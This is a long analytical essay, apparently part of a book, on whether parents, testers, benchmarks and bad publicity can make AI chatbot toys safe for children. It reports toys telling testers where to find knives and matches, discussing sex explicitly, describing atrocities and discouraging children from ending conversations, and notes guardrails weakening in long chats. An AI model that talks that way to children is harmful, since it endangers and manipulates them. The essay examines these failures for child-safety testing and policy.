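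A claim like "educational" helps buyers only if it is harder for a careless company to make than for a careful one, and any company can print the word on a box. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* notes that many of these toys claim social and educational benefits for young children. But according to Spichak, the Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before language models became common in toys. Only one toy in those studies, a penguin-shaped reading robot called Luka, was on sale.

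Common Sense Media's tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 give another reason to doubt that parents can tell which products are safer. A parent who took these toys' educational claims as a sign of general care would have been mistaken. Klein reports that all three claimed to be educational but often gave wrong answers to questions about history, science and other subjects. About 27 percent of the toys' responses weren't suitable for children. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe.

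Averaging hundreds of star ratings cancels out the mistakes of individual parents but not a mistake they all make. The child care parents' scores were still more than a point too high after Mocan averaged thousands of them. Reviews also can't reveal that a company's server is insecure if no reviewer can see how the company protects it.

Reviews pool the experience of many families, so they should be better at revealing shocking replies, but they can still miss rare ones. Suppose 2,000 families own a talking toy bear that says something alarming to one child in 200, or ten children in all. If half of their parents find out and one in ten of those writes a review, the expected number of reviews that mention it is 0.5. A shopper who reads every review would then have, at best, about an even chance of learning about the problem.

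### What a parent would have to read

A parent could learn far more from transcripts than from a review, but transcripts take a long time to read. If a child talks with a toy for half an hour a day, and together they produce 100 words a minute, a month of transcripts would contain 90,000 words. A parent who reads 250 words a minute would need six hours to read them.

Judging a conversation also takes longer than reading it. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which four parents took three to five times as long to check conversations with several turns as to check single questions and answers. The longer conversations raised largely the same concerns, so a parent who skims single exchanges may catch much of what would worry her. But Driscoll and colleagues warn that some harms emerge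 only after several turns, and she would miss those.

Most parents would probably read only a sample of their child's transcripts. A mother who reads three days of transcripts a month has a 10 percent chance of seeing an alarming reply that the toy gives once that month. If the toy gives such replies on five different days, her chance of seeing at least one rises to a little over 40 percent. Sampling can therefore catch common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, including the severe ones that parents fear most.

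A transcript can also leave out important things a child says. When Gabbo misheard the child who said "I'm sad," for example, a transcript from its software would not have shown those words. A parent would learn more by being in the room, and the Cambridge researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family spaces.

When parents see an exchange, they can spot subtle problems. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 simulated exchanges. In one, a child asks about climbing on the roof to see the stars better, and the chatbot's answer sounds helpful but subtly undermines a parent's approach to safety. Many parents objected that the chatbot missed what lay behind a child's question. The researchers had picked exchanges that were likely to concern some parents, so the study can't show how often parents would catch a problem in an ordinary transcript. It does suggest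 that finding the relevant part of a transcript is a bigger obstacle for parents than understanding it.

A summary of the child's conversations would save a parent time, but the company that writes it also wants the family to renew. A parent who relies on it is in a similar position to the child care parents who relied on the director. She could check the summary by asking her child about the conversations.

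### Alerts, linked accounts and an older child's privacy

Most parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study wanted a text message or similar alert when their child raised a sensitive subject. Driscoll and colleagues describe cruder existing controls from Google, Apple and Microsoft, which let parents switch a chatbot on or off or block it. These controls limit a child's exposure, but parents can't use them to learn how well the chatbot behaves.

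In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent link her ChatGPT account to her teenager's. Linking the accounts reduces graphic content, romantic or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals unless the parent turns the protections off, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*. She can also set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety alerts to more situations, such as when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to the updated version of its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It keeps the alerts narrow and does not intend them to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

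Narrow alerts make sense because broad ones can be mostly false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 teenagers with linked accounts were in serious danger, a broad alert that caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would send about 116 alerts, about one in seven of them correct. A narrower alert might catch only ten of the 20 but raise just ten false alarms. Parents would take it more seriously, but ten families would hear nothing while their child was in danger. A year without an alert is therefore weak evidence that the conversations are safe, and parents can learn very little from it about whether the chatbot encourages dependence.

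The teenager must accept the parent's invitation to link and can undo the link later, although the parent then gets a notice. A teenager can also use another chatbot, or an account the parent doesn't know about. Driscoll and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 64 percent of parents did not know that their teen had used generative AI.

OpenAI could have given parents more power, but older children would have been worse off. A five-year-old loses little if his mother reads what he told a plush rocket, but a fifteen-year-old who is asking about her sexuality or a parent's drinking may stop asking if she knows her parents will read it. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which controls that put surveillance ahead of a child's development caused tension, and heavy reliance on restrictions left children less able to manage risks themselves. Monitoring a teenager closely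 enough to compare two chatbots thoroughly would probably harm the teenager.

### How large the perceived share is likely to be

How well parents can tell a safer product from a riskier one depends on the kind of harm. They can probably tell fairly well which of two toys converses well and which ignores or confuses a child, especially if they have tried both. They are much less able to compare products on rare or slow harms, and they can barely compare how well two companies protect recordings.

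Suppose the $40 of expected harm in the earlier safety model consists of $10 from unsuitable content, $10 from data exposure and $20 from dependence and other slow harm. A parent who detects 40 percent of a difference in the first, none in the second and 15 percent in the third perceives 17.5 percent of the difference overall. These percentages are guesses, but the child care and Cambridge evidence makes figures near 100 percent hard to defend. At 17.5 percent, even a parent who counted harm to her child at 1.8 times its cost would reward a company for less than a third of the harm it prevented.

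Transcripts and alerts come too late to help with a first purchase, but they can help parents judge a product's safety when deciding whether to renew a subscription. This gives the maker of a $10-a-month toy a reason to improve its conversations that the maker of a bear sold for a single upfront price doesn't have.

What parents can observe also affects which kinds of safety a company will pay for. In the child care data, Mocan found limited evidence that nonprofit centers with very clean reception areas provided worse care in ways that parents found hard to observe. A toy company that knows what parents can check has a similar reason to spend its safety budget on a polite first conversation and a neat parents' app, and to put off securing its server.

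## Whether testers can establish how a product will talk to a child

A company that neglects what parents can't check might behave differently if professional testers could check it. Reviewers, certifiers and courts all need such testers. People who want sellers to prove safety before a sale need them most, because someone has to decide what counts as proof.

Older hazards such as lead are fairly simple to test for. US rules limit lead to 100 parts per million in a children's toy and 90 parts per million in its paint, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the PIRG Education Fund's annual toy report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory can measure the lead in one plastic truck and learn a good deal about the rest of the batch, and the truck will contain the same amount next year.

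Talking toys used to be easier to check. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent a child's words to a server, which chose the best reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A tester could have read them all. A language model composes its replies during the conversation, so testers have no complete list to read.

### Why one conversation doesn't settle the matter

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software usually picks partly at random among the more likely ones. The same question can therefore get different answers. When Murray and colleagues told Curio's Grok, a plush rocket, that they were leaving, it sometimes said goodbye cheerfully and sometimes replied "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something together instead.

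The toy may also mishear the question. In a BBC test described in TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*, a tester asked a teddy bear sold for children as young as three where babies come from. It replied "I can't help with killing you," apparently because it had misheard. Miko 3 sometimes mistook its own name for the name of a violent video game and began talking about the game, even when PIRG's researchers had set the user's age to 5. Testers will miss these faults if they type questions directly into the language model. Speaking to the toy will reveal some of them, but an adult will probably find fewer than a three-year-old would.

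Memory makes each child's toy different. If a toy stores what a child has told it and adds this to the model's instructions, just 20 yes-or-no facts could produce more than a million different sets of instructions. A tester with a new account tests the toy as it is on the first day, but a lonely child may have been telling it about his loneliness for six months.

Parents can also change the product. Kumma's owners could choose its language model on a website. With the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told PIRG's researchers where to find matches. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light one.

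### Guardrails in a long conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." One likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Suppose a toy's instructions are 500 words long, and the child and the toy together produce 100 words a minute. The instructions make up five-sixths of the text after one minute but a ninth after 40 minutes. Length isn't the only thing that determines how much a piece of text influences the model. Its later replies also tend to follow the pattern of its earlier ones. Murray and colleagues note that guardrails fail especially often when the user approaches a forbidden subject gradually.

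Short tests can therefore be badly misleading. If a toy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of saying something unsuitable in each of the first ten minutes of a conversation and a 1 in 500 chance in each minute after that, it would do so in about 0.1 percent of ten-minute conversations but 6 percent of 40-minute ones. Murray and colleagues advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child.

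A maker can avoid the problem by designing the toy not to retain earlier exchanges. PIRG's researchers found that Miko 3 usually kept nothing from one question to the next, so each question in effect started a new conversation. That probably made the toy a duller companion, but it also made it easier to test.

### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a toy and hear nothing unsuitable. If the toy fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/*n*.

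| Conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Testing time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 15 hours |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 150,000 hours |

Testers who find no failures in 300 conversations still cannot rule out a failure rate of just under 1 in 100. A toy that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass their test about 74 percent of the time. A single tester would have to talk to the toy full time for about nine months to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

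A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations still matters when a toy is popular. If 100,000 children each talk to it five times a week, they hear 500 failures a week in 500,000 conversations. A parent who overhears five conversations has a 0.5 percent chance of hearing a failure. Over a year, a child has 260 conversations and about a 23 percent chance of hearing at least one failure.

Comparing two toys takes even more work than checking one. If one fails in 2 percent of conversations and the other in 1 percent, testers need about 2,300 conversations with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A magazine that tries each toy for an afternoon can identify a terrible one but can't reliably rank two decent ones.

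### When the conversations are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the 300 conversations consist of 30 scripts, each run ten times. A toy that handles a script well once will often do so again, so a repeat adds less information than a new script would. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per script and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 conversations are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to roughly 5.5 percent.

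Failures can also cluster in certain homes. The rate could still be 1 in 1,000 overall, but with every failure in the 1 percent of homes where a child keeps returning to a subject that the guardrails handle badly. The 500 failures a week would then all reach the same 1,000 children, each of whom would hear one about every two weeks. If researchers recorded 30 conversations in each of ten randomly chosen homes, they would have a 90 percent chance of missing all the affected homes and finding no failures.

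A mistake in a model update could make every toy that uses the model start failing on the same day. Testers could not have predicted this from 3,000 conversations without a failure the week before.

### Asking dangerous questions on purpose

Testers can save a great deal of time by raising dangerous subjects themselves. Suppose 1 percent of children's conversations turn to knives, matches or pills, and a toy fails in a fifth of those. It then fails in 1 of every 500 conversations, and testers who ran 300 ordinary conversations would miss the problem more than half the time. If they ran 300 conversations about those subjects instead, they would see about 60 failures. If they saw none, the upper limit on the toy's failure rate for those subjects would be 1 percent, which is 1 in 10,000 of all the child's conversations.

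To calculate an overall rate this way, testers need to know how often children raise each subject. Toy companies can find out from their transcripts, but outsiders have to guess. A regulator could require companies to share those figures without sharing the conversations.

The method also finds only the faults that testers think to look for. A tester who asks a plush cat about knives and matches may not think to ask about massacres.

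### PIRG's tests in 2025

PIRG's researchers ran this kind of test in 2025. They bought four toys, including some of the best-known, for under $200 each. One, the $97 Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, both at the start of a conversation and later in longer conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour.

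| Test | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous household objects | Refused most questions but helped to locate plastic bags | Refused most questions but helped to locate matches and plastic bags | Helped to locate pills, knives, plastic bags and matches |
| Adult subjects, early on | Often changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
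| Adult subjects, later on | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a conversation beyond a few exchanges | Discussed sex explicitly |
| User says goodbye | Sometimes discouraged leaving | Sometimes discouraged leaving | Said it would be there when the user came back |

Kumma also brought up sexual subjects that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This is worse than answering questions about them, because a young child may not know enough to ask.

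These results prove that the toys could fail, but not how often they would fail with children. Child development experts approved the methods, but the testers were adults and no children took part. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to phrase some of the questions the way they did. The results also depend on how hard the tester pushes. A friend of a *New York Times* reporter got another Curio toy to say where to find guns and bleach, but only after more aggressive prompting than PIRG used.

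Testing with an adult may make a toy look worse or better than it would with a child. Adults can follow a long and suggestive conversation that a five-year-old would abandon, but they are less likely to mumble, ask the same question repeatedly or treat the toy's suggestions as instructions. Arif and colleagues found that models answer more safely when the speaker seems to be a child, which is another reason an adult's results may differ from a child's.

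Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. When they asked Miko 3 whether the events in the Bible really happened, it called the book "a mix of history and imagination." Some parents would be content with that answer and others would be angry. Testers don't have this difficulty with lead because lawmakers have already set the limit.

### The tests in 2026

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and NBC News ran its own tests. The table gives the main results for six toys.

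| Toy | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | PIRG | Talked explicitly about sex, listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | PIRG | Talked explicitly about sex and said where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags |
| FoloToy's Kumma | PIRG | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even longer ones |
| Curio's Grok | PIRG | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
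| Ropet Kamomo | PIRG | Listened whenever it was on and took unexpected photos |
| Contixo AI Pixie-Paw | NBC News | Described historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail |

Alilo's bunny had also given sexually explicit answers the year before, and PIRG concluded that the company's fix was inadequate, according to Daily Voice.

Kumma's improvement is encouraging but hard to explain. OpenAI cut off Kumma's maker after the 2025 tests, as OPB reported, and within weeks the maker was using a newer model. The improvement could have come from that model, from better filters or instructions, or from chance. Even if testers held ten long conversations with Kumma and found no problems, it could still be failing in as many as one in four such conversations.

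The share of the whole market that is unsafe also can't be estimated from these seven toys. Two of them talked explicitly about sex. Even if PIRG had picked all seven at random, the share of toys on the market that do this could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent.

Testers can more easily establish that Ropet takes photos when it shouldn't. The company claims that a setting called Minor Mode stops the toy from taking new photos, but the toy photographed a researcher while the setting was on, and that one photo disproves the claim. Testers can also observe what a camera or microphone does without having to imagine everything a child might say.

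NBC tested five toys in late 2025. One, a plush toy called Miiloo, gave instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife, and insisted that Taiwan was part of China. NBC's tests the following year included a plush cat that Contixo advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple."

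Tangermann wrote that the toy cat was "eagerly" describing atrocities. Two weeks later, in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026), he wrote that testers could easily coax it into doing so. Far more children would hear such stories from a toy that tells them unprompted than from one that needs coaxing. A parent would need to know what the tester said first, and how many other conversations passed without trouble, to judge the danger.

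Reports of results often leave out such details. In a photo caption for *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, Carley (2026) says that a toy yeti called the Ebloma ILY guided children to batteries and plastic bags, but does not name the tester. Results from different testers are also hard to combine. For example, Common Sense Media set its test accounts to ages 6 to 13, while PIRG set Miko 3 to age 5. Common Sense Media found that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable, but these were answers to its own test questions, and the share in ordinary play could be much lower.

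### Benchmarks for models that talk to children

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Because a computer can ask the questions, researchers can test dozens of language models in the time PIRG needs to test one toy.

Shaun Khoo, Gabriel Chua and Rachel Shong built *MinorBench* (2025) after studying how students at a middle school used and misused a chatbot. It contains 299 questions on subjects such as danger, sex, self-harm and drugs, and measures how often a model refuses to answer. They tested six models with several sets of instructions and found that refusals varied substantially. This suggests that a toy company can't rely on the score of the model it rents, because the company's own instructions may make the toy safer or less safe.

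*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues, uses 200 questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, divided between two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. People judged whether each model complied and scored its answer from 0 to 5. This scale can distinguish a blunt refusal from a helpful one. A benchmark that only counts refusals could mark "I'm not sure about that" as a successful reply to a child who says that someone is hurting her, even though she needs more help than that.

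Wenpeng Xing and colleagues tested 47 models on the 1,283 questions in *SproutBench* (2025), which also covers children under 7 and includes emotional dependence. Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age-appropriateness. If the same is true of toys, a company that makes its bear livelier may also make it less suitable for a small child. But a correlation across models doesn't prove that one causes the other.

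These three benchmarks rely mainly on single questions, so they can miss guardrails that weaken as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), by Abhejay Murali and colleagues, uses a language model to play children at four stages of development in longer conversations with the models being tested. This allows long tests without exposing real children to harm, but the simulated children may speak in tidy sentences that sound like an adult's idea of a child.

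All four benchmarks test language models rather than toys, so they leave out the microphone, the speech recognition and the company's own filters. A model's supplier can also train it on published questions, which raises its score without necessarily making it safer on other questions. The 2025 scores apply to models that many companies have since replaced. Testers can use benchmarks to reject a model that fails badly, but a good score can't show that a toy is safe.

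Scoring is another source of error. Researchers usually need software to flag the bad conversations when there are thousands to check. Suppose a toy fails in 3 of 3,000 conversations and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A person would then have to read about 33 conversations instead of 3,000. But if the software misses a third of real failures, finding no failures in 3,000 conversations rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 670, rather than 1 in 1,000.

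A good test of a toy would probably use both methods. Software could hold thousands of long conversations with the toy's complete system, including its instructions and filters, and people could then talk aloud to toys bought from shops. Recordings of children's speech, made with their parents' permission, would help testers find out what the toys mishear.

### When an update calls for a new test

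Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares Amazon's new checks on AI toys to the screening it might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets. But unlike those products, an AI toy can receive new software after it passes a test. Pendley (2026) warns in the subheading of *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a bear bought in November "may change by February." Kumma changed even faster, and PIRG's 2025 results for it with GPT-4o were out of date within weeks.

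A full test after every update would cost too much. If testers earn $30 an hour, 1,500 hours of conversation cost $45,000, or $9 for each of the 5,000 bears that the small importer sells. Full tests of monthly updates would cost $540,000 a year, more than the importer earns from all its sales. It makes more sense to fit each test to what the update changed.

| Change | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A different language model, or a new version of the same one | Full test, including long spoken conversations |
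| New instructions or filters | Automated test on dangerous subjects, then a full test if the results get worse |
| New or longer memory | Long conversations with several invented children's histories |
| New speech recognition | Spoken test using recordings of children |
| A lower recommended age | Full test with questions suited to the younger children |
| A new color scheme in the parents' app | None |

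Even small changes to the model's instructions are worth testing automatically. For example, deleting a line that gives the child's age could make the toy's answers less safe.

An automated test might consist of 500 difficult questions. If the approved version of a toy fails on 1 percent of them, testers should expect about five failures per run. They could require a full test whenever an update produces ten or more. A toy that hadn't changed would trigger a full test only about 3 percent of the time. The rule would catch almost all updates that raised the failure rate to 4 percent, but only a little over half of those that raised it to 2 percent. Adding questions would make the test more sensitive. Testers should also replace some questions regularly so that companies can't prepare the answers.

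Testers also need to find out when a toy has changed. The company selling it may not know if its supplier alters the model, so its contract with the supplier should require a fixed version or notice of any change. An outside tester could buy toys anonymously and repeat the 500 questions on unannounced dates. The tester should be anonymous because a toy's replies come from the company's server, which could give known testers a safer version. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

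If companies had to pass a full test before every change, they might delay improvements or leave a dangerous fault in place for months while they waited for a result. When PIRG reported Kumma's sexual conversations, families needed a fix at once. A company should be able to switch off a feature or tighten a filter immediately and test the change afterwards, but a switch to a cheaper model can wait for the test.

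## Whether bad publicity makes sellers safer

PIRG's testers can generate bad publicity for a toy company, but the company will become more careful only if that publicity costs it more than safety would. Economists have measured the cost of such publicity most thoroughly for toys with lead paint. The case is partly comparable to chatbots because parents can't see lead and its effects on a child's brain appear late.

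### The toy recalls of 2007

In 2007 the CPSC announced 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, more than twice as many as in 2006. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, examined what American families bought afterwards. They used monthly sales estimates for infant and preschool toys from January 2005 to December 2007, based on a consumer panel's purchases. Because families buy about half of their toys before Christmas, they compared sales in the last quarter of each year.

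According to the 2009 working paper by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, about 78 percent of the recalled toys were already off sale, and shops removed the rest. The study therefore measured whether families also avoided toys that had not been recalled.

| Maker of infant and preschool toys | Recalls in 2007 | Change in Christmas sales, 2006 to 2007 | Change after adjusting for sales early in the year |
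|---|---|---|---|
| All makers | | −13% | −24% |
| Mattel | 12 | −17% | −18% |
| RC2 | 3 | −11% | −49% |
| Hasbro | 2 | −3% | −25% |
| VTech | 0 | +1% | −27% |
| LeapFrog | 0 | −22% | −34% |
| Tomy | 0 | −60% | −74% |

The last column compares each Christmas with the first three months of the same year, because a company with growing sales would have expected a better Christmas. Sales fell on both measures, but the companies with the most recalls did not clearly lose the most. Mattel had 12 recalls and did better than the market on the adjusted measure, while Tomy had none and did far worse.

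Freedman and colleagues also compared 203 combinations of company and toy type. When a company recalled one type of toy, its sales of that type fell by about 30 percent relative to its other types. But sales of those other types were unusually strong. Together, the estimates imply that sales of the recalled type fell by about a quarter from 2005 to 2007. Sales at companies with no recalls fell by about as much. The estimates are imprecise, so the true declines could differ.

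Families reacted more strongly to famous recalls. After adjustment, sales fell by more than half for RC2's Thomas the Tank Engine vehicles and Mattel's Dora the Explorer and Sesame Street figures. Without the adjustment, the fall for Thomas was only 11 percent, because RC2's sales of those vehicles had doubled early in the year. Recalls that appeared in more than 100 newspaper articles reduced sales of the same type of toy, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect.

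These results weaken one argument that reputation makes sellers safer. In the earlier example, a company that sold ordinary toys as well as a talking bear had more to lose from a scandal, because parents would avoid everything it made. In 2007 parents did not do this. Some may have seen no connection between a painted figure and a plastic piano, and others may not have known that Mattel owned Fisher-Price. Mattel could also promote the toys it hadn't recalled.

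Investors did distinguish between companies. From late May to the end of 2007, shares in toymakers with recalls lost about 26 percent of their value, compared with 8 percent for those without. But share prices did not fall consistently when a company announced a recall, so Freedman and colleagues interpret the decline as a gradual response to an industry-wide problem.

The recalls may not have caused the whole drop in sales. The American economy was also weakening by that Christmas, and the scandal affected every group of toymakers, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. However, book sales were flat, video game sales rose by about 43 percent, and a third of adults in an October poll said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls.

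### Why careful companies lose customers too

Economists call a loss that spreads to other companies a spillover. Suppose ten toy companies each earn $1 million at Christmas, and a scandal at one of them cuts each company's earnings by a quarter. The careless company loses $250,000, and the other nine together lose $2.25 million. If prevention would have cost the careless company $400,000, it would have saved the industry $2.5 million but left that company $150,000 worse off. If families had blamed only the careless company and stopped buying from it, it would have lost $1 million, and prevention would have left it $600,000 better off.

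Spillover also reduces the reward for being careful. In the earlier example with a $15 margin, reputation kept a company honest only if parents had about a 15 percent chance each season of catching it cheating. If a careful company expects other companies' scandals to cut its later sales by a quarter, it has less future profit to protect, and the chance of being caught must be about 20 percent to keep it honest.

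The spillover in 2007 was largest between similar products. Adjusted sales of Thomas vehicles from companies other than RC2 fell by 43 percent, about twice as much as sales of unrelated toys did. But after Mattel recalled its Dora figures, sales of other companies' Dora products, which were not figures, rose by over 40 percent.

AI toys are probably more like the Thomas trains. Parents can't tell which companies tested their talking plush animals. Those who avoid all of them after one scandal may be acting sensibly, since several toys may use the same language model. But a seller with a tiny market share bears little of the damage it does to the industry's reputation. Mattel and Hasbro, which together had about 30 percent of US toy sales at the time of the recalls, had more reason to care about that reputation. Freedman and colleagues conclude that toymakers as a group invested too little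 in safety and would benefit from common standards.

### What happened after connected toys leaked

Connected toys have had their own scandals since 2015, and four of them allow a closer look at what happens to the seller.

| Product | What the seller left exposed | Who found it | How long parents did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTech's app store and chat service, 2015 | Details of about 4.8 million parents and 6.4 million children, with some photos and chats | A hacker, who told a reporter at Motherboard | 13 days after the break-in |
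| My Friend Cayla, banned in Germany in 2017 | A Bluetooth connection through which a nearby stranger could listen and speak | The security firm Pen Test Partners, and later Norway's Consumer Council | Months, from the doll's launch in 2014 to a public demonstration in early 2015 |
| CloudPets, 2017 | Over 800,000 accounts and links to about 2 million voice messages | Security researchers, including Victor Gevers and Troy Hunt | About two months at least |
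| Bondu, 2026 | More than 50,000 chat transcripts, with children's names and birth dates | The researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis | Unknown |

Outsiders could prove all four failures. Hunt checked the VTech records with people listed in them. CloudPets' database had no password, and anyone with a phone could connect to a Cayla doll from about 30 feet away.

Discovery still depended on luck. VTech learned of the break-in when the reporter asked about it, and a different hacker might have sold the data quietly. Thacker looked at Bondu because a neighbor had ordered its toys for her children. He and Margolis found that they could enter the company's web portal with any Google account. Nobody knows how many similar weaknesses remain unreported, so judging by these cases would overstate a careless company's chance of getting caught.

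Companies also differed in how they responded. Bondu closed its portal within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with proper login checks. Spiral Toys, the maker of CloudPets, did not answer researchers' warnings, and criminals got into the database and demanded a ransom. Cayla is the most discouraging case for the idea that bad publicity makes sellers safer. Pen Test Partners demonstrated the doll's weakness in early 2015, but the Norwegian researchers could still connect to it in late 2016. Germany's telecommunications regulator then banned it as a disguised listening device and told parents to destroy it.

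VTech had the most to lose but seems to have lost little. In 2018 it paid $650,000 to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, the American law on children's online data. That was about 22 cents for each of the nearly 3 million American children with profiles. VTech's revenue fell 1 percent to about $1.9 billion in the year of the breach, then rose 12 percent the following year. This growth doesn't prove that parents forgave the company, because VTech also sells telephones and makes electronics for other firms, and it bought its rival LeapFrog in 2016.

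Spiral Toys, by contrast, had little future profit to protect, because its shares had lost nearly all their value before the leak became public. Walmart, Target and Amazon didn't stop selling its CloudPets toys until June 2018, more than a year later. They stopped after research commissioned by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found that the toys still had security flaws. Spiral Toys appears to have stopped operating without paying a fine. Bondu doesn't appear to have paid one either. It is private and doesn't publish sales figures, so the effect of its own leak on its business is unknown.

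Campaigners called Mattel's Hello Barbie a surveillance device before it went on sale in 2015 for about $75. Researchers also found security flaws in its app and servers, and Mattel's partner ToyTalk fixed many of them quickly. The doll sold poorly and Mattel dropped it within a few years. Privacy fears may have contributed, but so may its price and its limited, scripted conversation. In 2017 Mattel also cancelled Aristotle, a smart speaker for children's bedrooms, after protests from campaigners and members of Congress. Mattel said the product didn't fit its new strategy. Bad publicity may therefore have helped keep a famous company out of the market, and may have done so again when Mattel delayed its product with OpenAI.

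Bad publicity should put more pressure on sellers after a data breach than after a harmful conversation. Researchers can count the records in an exposed database and show a reporter how they gained access. A harmful conversation leaves at most a transcript in one family's account, and a reporter may not be able to get the toy to repeat it. To publicize it, the parents would have to publish what their child said. If companies can survive a proven leak of millions of children's details, they have even less to fear from a conversation that only one family heard.

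### Two companies after the same bad news

Testers can get around this problem by producing the harmful conversations themselves, as PIRG did in 2025. Its results embarrassed two companies in particular, FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, and Alilo, which makes the Smart AI Bunny.

FoloToy immediately paused sales of its AI toys after PIRG's report. OpenAI suspended the company a day after the report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The National (2025) reported that, according to PIRG, FoloToy changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. The bear was on sale again by December, and it did better in PIRG's 2026 tests.

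Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review." A year later its bunny again gave PIRG sexually explicit answers, including advice on restraints, Daily Voice reports. The company was still charging $4.99 a month for the chatbot.

Alilo may have tried to fix the bunny and failed, so its failure doesn't prove that it didn't care what parents thought. FoloToy may just have been lucky with the language model it switched to.

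Pressure from a supplier is a more convincing explanation than pressure from parents. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its model within a day, while parents' purchases might have taken a whole Christmas season to affect the company. OpenAI also investigated whether Alilo was using its technology, but said it had no contract with the company, so it couldn't suspend Alilo. Whichever company provided Alilo's model seems not to have forced Alilo to make its toy safe.

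FoloToy also had to worry about business customers, because it supplies conversational systems to other toymakers. A toymaker about to sell a bear under its own name has more reason than a parent to read PIRG's report. Two companies are too few to tell which of these explanations matters most.

A third company, Miko, gives the market's defenders some support. PIRG criticized its Miko 3 robot in 2025 for discouraging children from leaving. In 2026, Giella reports, PIRG's researchers found that the robot was less likely to protest when they ended a conversation. Miko now cites PIRG's praise for the consistency of its guardrails, as a company would if it expected parents to reward safety. But Amazon removed Miko's products in the same sweep as Alilo's, so Miko was hurt by the damage its rivals had done even though it was safer than they were.

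### When retailers act for parents

At first Amazon dealt with products one at a time. In November 2025, after OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, Amazon was still selling other bears whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, according to Futurism's *No Kidding*. A year later Amazon, eBay and the British government investigated a plush bunny for toddlers that had given sexualized answers. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that the bunny was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

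Removing one listing did little. *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the UK group Alliance 4 Children found a bunny back on sale from a different seller 48 hours after Amazon had taken it down. Amazon then removed it again. Reputation has the same weakness when a vendor sells an old bear under a new name, although here a different seller replaced the vendor.

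In mid-November 2026 NBC News told retailers about the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, the plush cat that described atrocities. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, was still offering it when Tangermann reported the story on November 17, but later dropped it. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by November 21 Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had also pulled products that PIRG had flagged.

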